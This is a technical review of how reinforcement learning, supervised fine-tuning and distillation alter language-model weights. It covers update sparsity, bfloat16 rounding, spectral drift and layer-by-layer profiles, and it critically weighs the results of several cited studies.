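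$$\|\Delta W\|_F \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}\,(1+o(1)),$$

where the last term approaches 1 as the budget shrinks. Cutting $K$ to a quarter halves the largest allowed change. The proof also assumes that the log-probabilities vary smoothly with the weights.

This result is weaker than it may look. The inequality limits each step, not the total change over a run. In a model with billions of weights, changing the weights in many directions hardly affects the output, so $\mu$ could be close to zero and the limit very loose. Zhu and colleagues do not estimate $\mu$ because measuring curvature in large reasoning models takes too much compute. Any sufficiently small step of supervised fine-tuning also satisfies the inequality, so it is not specific to reinforcement learning.

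The steering gate, which they call "model geometry", is about where the permitted change goes. They give each matrix its own KL budget $\delta_W$ and minimum curvature $\mu_W$, then apply a standard theorem about singular directions, the row and column patterns from which a matrix is built. Let $\theta_k$ be the largest angle by which the space of the $k$ strongest directions rotates. Then

$$\sin\theta_k \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\gamma_k} \le \frac{\sqrt{2\delta_W/\mu_W}}{\gamma_k}, \qquad \gamma_k = \sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}.$$

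Here $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the change, and $\gamma_k$, which must be positive, is the gap between the $k$th singular value of the starting matrix and the next. If $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is 0.1 and $\gamma_k$ is 2, the space can rotate by at most about three degrees, and no singular value can change by more than 0.1.

This result holds for any small change to any matrix. It proves that a small update leaves the strongest directions nearly in place, but not that reinforcement learning steers updates toward the others. A KL budget allows larger movements where curvature is low but does not force them. The case for steering therefore rests on experiments.

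Under the precision gate, the rounding rule from the worked example, a stored weight changes once its update exceeds about half the gap between neighboring representable values. With float32 master weights, updates accumulate, so many small steps can together change a stored weight even if each is too small to do so alone.

Zhu and colleagues found the same small rotations and avoidance of large weights in models trained with DPO and SimPO, which learn from fixed collections of answers. This result fits poorly with the theory's emphasis on the model's own sampled answers, because it shows that the pattern can arise without sampling during training.

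### Higher learning rates and more precise storage

If rounding hides most of the changes, larger steps should reveal them. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate and report that most of the visible sparsity disappeared, though they give no figures. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports the same trend across a sweep of learning rates. In that paper's experiments, the learning rate rose from zero to 0.000003 over the first 20 steps, and the share of weights changing per step peaked at about step 20. Learning rates above roughly 0.000005 made training unstable. Rounding therefore hides most individual steps at the learning rates where reinforcement learning works.

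Storing the weights more precisely should also reveal the changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They traced the sparse updates in their runs to bfloat16. The same training in float32 gave identical performance with no sparsity. They don't report the sparsity or accuracy figures for this comparison.

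Their learning rates for reinforcement learning ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00005, at least ten times the rate in Zhu and colleagues' runs. With float32 master weights, a rate of 0.00001 would move a typical weight to the next bfloat16 value after about three steps in the same direction. The sparsity in the bfloat16 runs therefore probably means that the weights were kept in bfloat16 during training, so rounding permanently discarded each step that was too small. The result is strong evidence that rounding can produce sparsity, but it doesn't show how much of the sparsity in other models comes from rounding.

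Changes too small for bfloat16 can still affect what a model does. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained a model at a learning rate of 0.000001 and tested it on 64 logic puzzles. With float32 weights, accuracy rose from 17% to 84% after one optimizer step. With weights rounded to bfloat16, it was still only 19% after three steps. A jump that large after one step may have more to do with answer format than with reasoning, but it shows that the changes lost to rounding are not negligible.

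Gao and Gao found that after a full training run, the float32 master weights could score 12 to 50 points below their rounded copy. The rounded copy generates the answers that are rewarded during training, so the float32 weights can drift away from the model being tested.

A model released in bfloat16 contains only the weight changes that survived rounding, so its new abilities must come from those changes. They are often as small as the format permits. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which works with the Olmo 3 models, reports that reinforcement learning at low learning rates moves released weights by about the gap between one bfloat16 value and the next.

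### Principal weights and small weights

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training avoids important weights by comparing the weights that changed with the principal weights, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each starting matrix. They used these as a proxy for high curvature because earlier work found that disturbing them sharply reduces reasoning performance. In layer after layer, reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance predicts and the smallest weights more often.

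Rounding alone would produce some of this pattern. Entries that are large in the approximation tend to be large in the original matrix, and large weights need larger updates before their stored values change. When Zhu and colleagues excluded principal weights that were small in the original matrix, the overlap with changed weights fell further. They interpret this as stronger avoidance of principal weights, but rounding would also produce it, because the remaining principal weights were the larger ones. Comparing principal and other weights of similar size would separate the two explanations better, as would repeating the count on float32 weights.

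The pattern of the changes is harder to explain by the rounding of unrelated steps. Zhu and colleagues mapped which weights changed in layer 13 of five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The changes formed stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of the output matrix. These stripes could come from whole rows or columns of small weights, or from gradients that push consistently on particular coordinates, and the maps alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

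They also compared the matrices' singular values and leading directions before and after training, which does not involve counting changed weights. Reinforcement learning left both nearly the same, while supervised fine-tuning shifted them much more, even in the two equally accurate UniReason models. This is good evidence that the methods reach similar accuracy through different changes, but weaker evidence of steering, since a smaller update would also disturb the matrices less.

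A more direct experiment was to train only selected weights. Zhu and colleagues started from the same distilled model, froze the remaining weights of its linear layers, and averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights trained | Share of linear-layer weights | Accuracy after 320 steps | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
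| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest accuracy at both points and moved the model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model most slowly. But the gaps are modest, and after 500 steps the non-principal half and the random 74% were level. Rounding could also contribute, because changes to large weights take longer to appear in the bfloat16 copy used to generate answers. The experiment shows that small and non-principal weights are good to train under these conditions, but not whether curvature or number format is the reason.

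LoRA adapters give a partial check because developers train them at much higher learning rates. PiSSA, a LoRA variant, starts its adapter from the strongest singular directions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA. It usually performed about as well at lower learning rates but often collapsed earlier at high ones. This is evidence against deliberately targeting the strongest directions, though training along them can still work.

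### Scrambling two layers

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of the pretrained weights most directly in their rotation experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base. They scrambled only two layers, both in the second half of the model, using two kinds of edit.

One edit rotated the value and output matrices. For each attention head, a unit that reads the earlier text in its own way, they multiplied both matrices by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates vectors without stretching them. If $C$ is the head's result before the output matrix, the edited layer computes

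$$(CR)(W_O R)^\top = C R R^\top W_O^\top = C W_O^\top,$$

because $RR^\top$ is the identity. Almost every individual entry of the two matrices changes, yet the layer's output is exactly the same. The other edit reordered the attention heads consistently across the query, key, value and output matrices, which also preserves the output.

They applied both edits to layer 20 and only the rotation to layer 25, then trained the model with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained the original model in two independent runs. These two ordinary runs changed many of the same positions in every layer. The overlap between an ordinary run and the run with scrambled weights dropped to chance level in layers 20 and 25 but stayed high in all the others.

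Where changes land inside a layer depends on that layer's own pretrained weights. This dependence is local, because scrambling one layer does not noticeably disturb the pattern of changes in neighbouring layers.

But the experiment does not establish that curvature determines which weights change. Reordering heads moves their weights to new positions, so a position-by-position comparison would find less overlap even if training changed the same heads in the same way. Rotation is more informative, but it also changes which entries are small, and therefore which ones can visibly change in bfloat16. A useful follow-up would undo each edit after training, in float32, before comparing the changes.

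The experiment also doesn't identify which layers matter for reasoning. Zhu and colleagues chose two layers to scramble and measured which positions changed inside them, but they didn't measure how much either layer contributed to accuracy. If they had scrambled layer 3 instead, its overlap would probably have dropped in the same way.

Comparing layers is difficult because a weight's starting size affects whether its change is visible after rounding. Suppose training moves every weight in two layers by 0.00002, and the weights are close to 0.01 in the first layer and 0.001 in the second. After rounding, every weight in the second layer looks changed and none in the first does, although training moved both layers by the same amount.

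## How the changes are distributed from the first layer to the last

Reinforcement learning changes every layer of a language model to a similar extent, according to most published depth profiles. The exceptions are mainly the normalisation weights, the embedding and the output head. Distillation also changes some types of matrix within a layer much more than others. The studies use different measures, though, and the same profile can look flat or sloped depending on the measure.

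### Similar sparsity at every depth

Mukherjee and colleagues plotted update sparsity, the share of weights that training left unchanged, for each layer and each type of matrix in one model trained with DPO and one trained with PRIME. In both models, the share was similar across nearly all layers and matrices. Only the PRIME results are evidence about reasoning, since the DPO model was trained on general preference data. But the two models' profiles look alike, which suggests that the even spread isn't specific to reasoning training.

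Wu and colleagues also find that updates are "independent of layer depth" in their profiles of RL models with 7 billion parameters. They write that "most updates occur in the intermediate layers", but they contrast these layers with the embedding, the output head and the normalisation weights. "Intermediate" therefore means every layer between the embedding and the output head, not just the middle third of the stack. The same reading applies to their fine-tuned models, whose changes they also place in the intermediate layers.

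Both profiles count changed weights using the fixed threshold of 0.00001, so a layer in which a third of the weights moved slightly looks the same as one in which a third moved a long way.

### Normalisation, embedding and output head

Both studies found that the normalisation weights almost never change. Rounding could explain this, because these weights typically start pretraining at 1, and neighbouring bfloat16 values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their own DPO and PRIME runs. At that rate, Adam would need about 7,800 typical steps in one direction to move such a weight far enough to round to the next value. Even a normalisation weight that pretraining had shrunk to 0.1 would need about 500. The stored files therefore can't show whether training left these weights unchanged or changed them too little to affect the rounded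 values.

Wu and colleagues found that the embedding changes little under either method. This is probably because each row belongs to one token and receives a gradient only when that token occurs in the text. Training on mathematics uses a small part of a vocabulary that may hold 150,000 tokens.

The output head changes little under RLVR but considerably under supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the labels that fine-tuning supplies, and the gradient suggests how that could work. If $x$ is the last vector, $p_j$ the probability of token $j$ and $y$ the token in the training text, the fine-tuning gradient for row $j$ of the head is

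$$(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y])\,x,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 if $j$ is the token in the text and 0 otherwise. When the model samples $y$ itself, the bracket averages to zero, so a row moves steadily only if its token tends to accompany higher or lower rewards. Text by another author contains some tokens more often than the model would write them, and it keeps pushing their rows in the same direction. The higher learning rates common in fine-tuning would also make more of the head's changes visible, and the profiles don't separate the two causes.

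### Singular values and directions across layers

Zhu and colleagues plotted spectral drift across all layers, measured as

$$\frac{\|\sigma(W_{\mathrm{trained}})-\sigma(W_{\mathrm{start}})\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_{\mathrm{start}})\|_2},$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the list of a matrix's singular values. They also plotted the largest angle by which the space of its strongest directions rotates. In models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the contrast between small changes after RLVR and much larger ones after supervised fine-tuning held across the layers.

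For RLVR, spectral drift mostly reflects the size of the update rather than a separate property of it. In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) calculated how much drift a random update would cause. A small update to an $n \times n$ matrix has $n^2$ independent directions, and only $n of them change the singular values to a first approximation. A random update therefore puts about $1/n$ of its squared size into those directions, or about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its size, which is 2.6% for $n = 1{,}500$.

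In a ProRL model, the drift in the singular values came to about 3% of the size of the whole update and 0.01% of the size of the weights. On a scale where a random update scores 1, RLVR averaged between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, while the distillation before it averaged between 89 and 1,364. This weakens the case that RLVR avoids changing the singular values, since a random update of the same size would preserve them about as well.

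For RLVR, spectral drift is roughly the relative norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so the low drift in every layer of the earlier plots means that the relative norm was low in every layer too. The plots therefore add evidence about the size of the changes to the evidence from counts. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't follow this rule. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports drifts of around 0.001 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.0001 for on-policy distillation and 0.00001 for RLVR.

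Rotation is harder to compare between layers because it depends on the gap $\gamma_k$ between neighbouring singular values as well as on the update. In the earlier example, reducing the gap from 2 to 0.2 would raise the limit on rotation from three degrees to 30. A layer may therefore show a peak in rotation because its singular values are closely spaced rather than because training changed it more.

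### The attention output projection

Distillation changes some types of matrix much more than others. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) compares six DeepSeek-R1 distilled models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) to the models they started from, using the norm of the weight difference for each matrix in each layer. The attention output matrix $W_O$ changed most in every model with at least 7 billion parameters. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, its change was at least twice that of any other matrix. In the smallest model, its change was the second largest.

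In the 32-billion-parameter model, the change in $W_O$ has at least twice the norm of the change in each feed-forward matrix, even though each feed-forward matrix has over five times as many weights. If every weight had moved equally far, the feed-forward change would have more than twice the norm of the $W_O$ change. The typical weight in $W_O$ must therefore have moved more than four times as far as the typical feed-forward weight.

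Shao and Wu also divided each weight's change by its starting value. The resulting distribution had two peaks for $W_O$ and one for every other matrix. This evidence is weaker because the ratio becomes very large for weights that start near zero, and Shao and Wu clipped it to between −1 and 1. If clipping moved extreme values to the ends of the range, it could have created the two peaks.

They concluded that $W_O$ is the most important component for reasoning, perhaps the only important one, and tested this in two ways. In one, they copied $W_O$ from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model into its base model, in all layers at once. The base model had solved 2 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the hybrid solved 6, one fewer than the distilled model. Copying either the query, key and value matrices or the feed-forward matrices instead reduced the score to zero.

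The result did not hold from 7 billion parameters upward, where copying $W_O$ made answers longer but did not notably improve accuracy. Shao and Wu attribute this to a large mismatch between the two models' normalisation weights, yet copying those weights as well did not restore the gain. A large mismatch also fits poorly with Wu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning hardly changes normalisation weights, though the two groups studied different models.

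In the other test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces and froze some of its matrices. Every run trained the embedding, the output head and the normalisation weights.

| Also trained | Weights trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | none | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Nothing else | 1.5 billion | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
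| $W_O$ | 3.2 billion | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| All four attention matrices | 5.6 billion | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 32.8 billion | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training $W_O$ was enough for the full gain on AIME and most of the gain on MATH-500, but for only a third of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training the other attention matrices as well lowered the AIME score by two problems. No run trained another type of matrix without $W_O$, so the query matrix or one of the feed-forward matrices might have done equally well.

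These findings are compatible with the even sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues found across matrices, because they counted the weights that changed after reinforcement learning, while Shao and Wu measured the size of changes after distillation. The findings also don't identify any particular depth, because both tests treated $W_O$ in all layers together.

### How the measure shapes the profile

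Which of two layers changed more can depend on the measure used. Suppose layers 5 and 25 of a model have 10,000 weights each. The weights in layer 5 all have size 0.01, and training changes 2,500 of them by 0.0004. The weights in layer 25 all have size 0.05, and training changes 900 of them by 0.001.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 25 | Which changed more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights changed | 25% | 9% | Layer 5 |
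| Norm of the change | $0.0004 \times \sqrt{2500} = 0.02$ | $0.001 \times \sqrt{900} = 0.03$ | Layer 25 |
| Norm of the starting weights | $0.01 \times \sqrt{10000} = 1$ | $0.05 \times \sqrt{10000} = 5$ | |
| Relative norm | 2% | 0.6% | Layer 5 |

Training changed the late layer 1.5 times as much as the early one by the absolute norm, but it changed the early layer more than three times as much as the late one by the relative norm. Both measures are valid, so whether a study concludes that training concentrates on early or late layers can depend on which norm it reports.

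With Adam, the absolute and relative norms of the weight changes are likely to follow different patterns across layers. Adam's steps don't scale with the weights, so changes in layers of equal size tend to have similar absolute norms if the gradients are equally consistent. The relative norm is then highest where the starting weights are smallest, so its slope across layers may reflect pretraining more than the training under study.

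A slope in the absolute norm is harder to dismiss, but it too can partly reflect how many weights each layer has. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the absolute change in the attention matrices of OLMo2-13B roughly doubles from the early layers to the last. Other profiles describe the shape of the update rather than its size. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), for example, the updates to a vision-language model are concentrated in fewer directions in the middle-to-late layers, which doesn't mean that those layers changed more.

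Differences between training methods are often large enough to appear whichever measure is used. In two comparisons, Yu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation left more weights unchanged than fine-tuning did, whether they used exact equality, fixed thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 or a threshold scaled to the weights. Small differences between layers may depend more on the measure, and the published profiles rarely include such checks.

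The share of weights reported as unchanged also depends on which parts of the model a study includes. The embedding and output head hold about a tenth of the weights in Qwen2.5-14B. If reinforcement learning left 70% of the weights in the layers unchanged and did not touch these two matrices, 73% of the weights in the whole model would be unchanged.

The choice of starting checkpoint can affect the profile even more than the choice of measure, as with DeepScaleR. *GRRR* (2026) likewise found that when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the combined change, and the two updates were almost orthogonal. The squared norms of orthogonal updates add, so a reinforcement-learning update with 1% of the fine-tuning update's norm increases the total norm by only 0.005%. An update that small could be confined to a single layer without visibly changing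 a layer-by-layer profile of the difference between the base and final models.

### What a flat profile rules out

If the profile is flat, training didn't change only one band of layers. If the absolute norm of the change is flat and the layers are equally large, the middle third of the layers holds about a third of the squared change. A flat count of changed weights isn't enough to show this, because the same share of weights could have changed ten times as much in the middle layers. For reinforcement learning, the counts and the spectral measures together make a strong concentration unlikely, at least in the models researchers have profiled.

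Training can change a layer that contributes nothing to the new behaviour. Even if the layer's gradients were mostly noise, Adam would still take steps of the usual length, and their random sum could visibly change many small weights. A layer with more consistent gradients would move further. A similar norm of change across layers therefore suggests that no band of layers had much more consistent gradients than the others, but it doesn't show that every layer's change was useful.

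Nor do equally large changes have equally large effects. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is approximately a sum over layers,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{\ell} \|G_\ell\|_F\,\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F \cos\phi_\ell,$$

where $G_\ell$ is the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the weights of layer $\ell$, and $\phi_\ell$ is the angle between the gradient and the update. A depth profile gives only the middle factor. Suppose two layers both have an update of norm 0.02 and a gradient of norm 5. If the cosine is 0.3 in one and 0.01 in the other, the first contributes 0.03 to the log-probability and the second 0.001. The profile would be flat although one layer did thirty times as much as the other.

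The flat profiles reported by Mukherjee and colleagues show that ordinary training updates all layers. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that reproducing the fully trained model's behaviour requires updating all layers, but the profiles don't establish this. They also repeated the training with the unchanged weights frozen and obtained nearly the same model. Because this left trainable weights throughout the stack, it did not test whether training could work without updating some of the layers.

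## Whether distillation itself spreads the changes

Offline distillation changes nearly every weight in a model, while reinforcement learning usually leaves most of them unchanged. Distillation itself may not cause this difference, because developers of distilled models also tend to use higher learning rates, train for more steps and use text that another model wrote. Any of these could explain the difference, and the best-controlled comparisons point mainly to the learning rate.

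### One model trained in three ways

Yu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models before and after training. Several pairs involve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (which they call R1-Qwen), the distilled model that DeepScaleR started from.

Yu and colleagues trained R1-Qwen further in two ways, with the same teacher, DeepScaleR, and the same mathematics problems. One was supervised fine-tuning on one DeepScaleR solution per problem, which is also offline distillation, but from a teacher much closer to R1-Qwen than DeepSeek-R1 is. The other was on-policy distillation.

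| Training | Starting model | Relative norm | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.94% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepScaleR's solutions | R1-Qwen | 0.83% | 26.6% |
| RLVR (DeepScaleR itself) | R1-Qwen | 0.07% | 77.9% |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | R1-Qwen | 0.05% | 83.0% |

DeepSeek's distillation moved the weights 165 times as far as DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both started from R1-Qwen, fine-tuning moved the weights only 11 times as far. Most of the difference therefore disappears when the starting model is the same.

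The contrast in the number of changed weights is more persistent. DeepSeek's distillation changed 4.4 times as many weights as the reinforcement learning did, and the fine-tuning still changed 3.3 times as many. DeepSeek's distillation changed almost every weight, so a count can't show how much further it went.

Fine-tuning also changed the weights much more than necessary. Copying DeepScaleR's weights outright would have changed R1-Qwen's by only 0.07%, but fine-tuning on DeepScaleR's solutions changed them by more than 11 times as much. The fine-tuned model was not clearly more accurate than the on-policy model either. On the AIME 2024 competition, R1-Qwen scored 29.2%, the fine-tuned model 38.3% and the on-policy model 39.4%. On AIME 2025, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead of the on-policy model, with 29.0% against 27.1%.

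On-policy distillation uses a teacher's signal at every token, as fine-tuning does, but its effect on the weights was close to that of RLVR. A token-by-token signal is therefore not enough to produce a large, dense change. The remaining possible explanations are the training text, the learning rate and the length of training, and the fine-tuned and on-policy models differ in all three.

### Learning rates and step counts

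DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings for its distilled models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 samples in batches of 64 for two to three passes, or 25,000 to 37,500 steps. The other settings, except DeepScaleR's, come from Yu and colleagues. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports training R1-Qwen at a learning rate of 0.000001, with an initial 1,000 steps as in DeepScaleR, so DeepScaleR's rate was probably similar.

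| Training | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0001, falling to 0.00001 | 25,000–37,500 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepScaleR's solutions | 0.00001, then falling | about 2,800 |
| RLVR (DeepScaleR itself) | probably 0.000001 | at least 1,000 |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.000001 | about 530 |

The step count for fine-tuning comes from a companion run with the same settings but a different teacher. The count for on-policy distillation assumes one pass over roughly 17,000 problems in batches of 128, with four optimizer steps per batch.

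The methods that moved the weights furthest also had the highest learning rates and the most steps, and a rough calculation shows how much this could explain. If Adam's steps go in random directions, a weight typically moves by the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Allowing for the falling learning rate, that would be about 0.00032 for fine-tuning and 0.000023 for on-policy distillation, a ratio of 14. If every step went in the same direction, the ratio would be about 26. The measured ratio is 17, between the two estimates.

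Yu and colleagues also ran both methods with a different teacher, JustRL. Fine-tuning then moved the weights by 0.72% and on-policy distillation by 0.12%, a ratio of only 6. In both cases, the ratio was no larger than the settings alone would predict. The text therefore isn't needed to explain the difference, though the calculation is too crude to rule out that it has an effect.

The learning rate looks more important than the number of steps. After 400 steps of fine-tuning on JustRL's solutions, only 43% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 70% after about 600 steps of an on-policy run with the same teacher but different problems. Further fine-tuning reduced the unchanged share to 29% by step 2,800.

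### Changing only who writes the text

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* varied these factors separately. Its main experiments distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Either the student or the teacher generated the answers, and in both cases training compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. The experiments also varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence, which determines whether the comparison is weighted by the teacher's probabilities or the student's. Each run lasted 150 steps, with three random seeds for each combination.

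The same work includes a test on mathematics with Qwen2.5 models, in which the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens instead of about 94 to 135. Each combination ran once, for up to 1,000 steps.

| Learning rate | Weights unchanged, main runs | Weights unchanged, mathematics runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 85.3–89.6% | 92–93% |
| 0.00005 | 51.9–60.0% | 63–70% |

Each range covers text written by the teacher and by the student, and both directions of the KL divergence. Raising the learning rate fivefold reduced the share of unchanged weights by 22 to 38 percentage points, while all the other choices together shifted it by no more than about eight. In the main runs, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own text in every matched comparison. If training on another model's text caused dense updates, it should have left fewer weights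 unchanged.

This result held even though the two kinds of text differed. At the start of training, the students gave the tokens of their own answers an average probability of about 80%, while the teachers gave the same tokens about 20%. The result also held without comparing full probability distributions. In another set of runs, training sampled a single token from the teacher at each position and raised the student's probability for it, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning when the text is teacher-written. The learning rate still had the largest effect on how many weights changed.

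There are two reasons for caution. The answers were short for a reasoning model, and a student learning to write thousands of tokens in a new style might need a larger change. The number format may also have exaggerated the effect of the learning rate. If the training software had kept float32 master weights, 150 steps at a rate of 0.00001 should have visibly changed far more than 15% of the weights. The software probably stored them in bfloat16 throughout, in which case a higher rate would let many more updates survive rounding.

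The results are still evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation that familiar text makes updates sparse, because a low learning rate produced very sparse updates even with unfamiliar text.

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* also compares the methods on Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning left 8.1% of the weights unchanged, on-policy distillation 51.6% and RLVR 77.2%. The fine-tuning run started from the base model and the other two from the fine-tuned model, so the gap between fine-tuning and on-policy distillation reflects the starting point as well as the method. The gap between on-policy distillation and RLVR is easier to attribute to the method, and it differs from the result for R1-Qwen, where on-policy distillation left slightly more weights unchanged than RLVR.

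The Qwen3 study attributes the gap to the teacher's token-by-token signal, which pushes the weights in more directions than a single reward does. Yu and colleagues also found that on-policy distillation changed more weights than RLVR in a vision-language model, leaving 66.8% unchanged compared with 88.0%. A teacher's signal may therefore spread the changes somewhat more widely, though not consistently. The teacher's size hardly matters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student kept between 50.3% and 51.7% of its weights unchanged with teachers of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

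### Reinforcement learning that changed most of the weights

JustRL, the other teacher in Yu and colleagues' experiments, is an exception to the usual contrast. Its developers trained it from R1-Qwen with GRPO, yet only 34.7% of its weights stayed unchanged. Its weights moved by 0.50%, nearly seven times as far as DeepScaleR's moved from the same starting model and not much less than the 0.72% produced by fine-tuning on JustRL's solutions. JustRL's singular values also shifted about 14 times as much as those of the fine-tuned model, the reverse of the usual pattern.

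The length of training is a plausible cause of this, since the long ProRL runs from R1-Qwen left similar shares of the weights unchanged. Training took about 15 days on 32 GPUs. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Nothing else in the training method is unusual enough to explain the result. *JustRL* (2025) describes a deliberately simple recipe with one uninterrupted stage, fixed settings and a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct.

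The student distilled from JustRL, trained on its own text, moved by only 0.12% and kept 69.8% of its weights unchanged. A student can therefore learn from a teacher through a much smaller and sparser update than the teacher's own. JustRL's student still moved more than twice as far as DeepScaleR's with the same learning rate and problems, so the choice of teacher has some effect.

Fine-tuned models vary at least as much. Two of the models Wu and colleagues surveyed, including the outlier MiniMath, also started from R1-Qwen. Across the two studies, fine-tuning from R1-Qwen left 12% to 60% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 35% to 78%. One could not reliably predict from the method's name alone whether a particular update was sparse.

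### The depth profile of on-policy distillation

Yu and colleagues plotted relative norm and update sparsity for every type of matrix in every layer of R1-Qwen after on-policy distillation. All the main attention and feed-forward matrices changed across the model's depth. No group of matrices changed by more than 0.14%, and none consistently changed more than the others.

The vision-language model shows a similar pattern across whole components. Its image encoder changed by 0.13%, its language layers by 0.14% and the component connecting them by 0.16%, with about two thirds of the weights unchanged in each. Training used only geometry problems with images, so one might have expected the image encoder or the connecting component to stand out more.

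On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning both make small, sparse updates that reach every layer. Offline distillation therefore can't reach more layers, so if it spreads the changes more, it must do so by changing more weights within each layer or changing them by larger amounts.

The even spread of changes across matrices also differs from Shao and Wu's finding that the attention output matrix changed most in DeepSeek's distilled models. This difference may come from the training method or from how the changes were measured, since Yu and colleagues divided each change by the size of the starting weights and Shao and Wu did not.

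### GRPO and fine-tuning on the same problems

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) report less even profiles in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on school-level mathematics problems, once with GRPO on its own answers and once with supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems. Both runs used the same prompt format, batch size, random seed and learning-rate warm-up schedule.

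The change in each matrix of each layer was measured by the normalised Frobenius norm of the weight difference. The query and key matrices changed most under both methods, especially in the middle layers, while the value and output matrices changed less. Fine-tuning produced much larger changes overall. It also changed the feed-forward matrices of the middle layers more than those of the early layers.

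Rajani and colleagues suggest that GRPO mainly changes which tokens attention draws on, and that the information attention passes along stays much the same. They also suggest that fine-tuning damages factual knowledge stored in the middle feed-forward layers. Fine-tuning improved MATH-500 scores more than GRPO did, but it lowered scores more on most knowledge-heavy benchmarks.

The learning rates make both comparisons hard to interpret. GRPO worked best at about 0.000001 and fine-tuning at about 0.00005, a fiftyfold difference that Rajani and colleagues acknowledge as an important confound. They tried to narrow the gap by raising GRPO's rate to 0.00001, still a fifth of the fine-tuning rate, but its rewards collapsed after about 100 steps. Adding a KL penalty and limiting the updates more tightly made training slightly more stable, but the resulting model did worse on every benchmark.

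The loss of knowledge may have the same cause. In the main runs of *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate. At five times that rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of who wrote the text.

Changes to the query and key matrices peak in the middle layers under both methods, so the peak doesn't help to distinguish distillation from reinforcement learning. It is still one of the few signs that reinforcement learning favours a particular depth. It is also more informative than the difference in how much the two methods changed the weights, because a difference in overall learning rate can't easily explain why some matrices changed more than others within one run. But the peak comes from one run of each method on one model, OLMo-2, which had already been through RLVR before these experiments.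 OLMo-2 also normalises its queries and keys, which Qwen2.5 and Llama models don't, and this could affect how far those matrices move.

Because the query and key matrices had changed most, Rajani and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with only those matrices trainable. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

In another run, they froze the feed-forward matrices of layers 20 to 26, hoping to protect factual knowledge. Accuracy on MATH-500 held steady, the loss on the school-level benchmark GSM8K shrank slightly, and the score on GPQA Diamond rose above the original model's. Results on the remaining benchmarks were poor.

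This is weak evidence about the middle layers in either direction. OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers, so the frozen layers are mostly in the last third. Rajani and colleagues also chose them by causal tracing rather than by how much their weights had changed. Hase and colleagues had found that causal tracing poorly predicts where editing a model will work.

### What "more broadly" can mean

Developers' usual recipes for offline distillation change more weights, and by larger amounts, than their usual recipes for reinforcement learning do. The difference is large, and it remains when both start from the same model.

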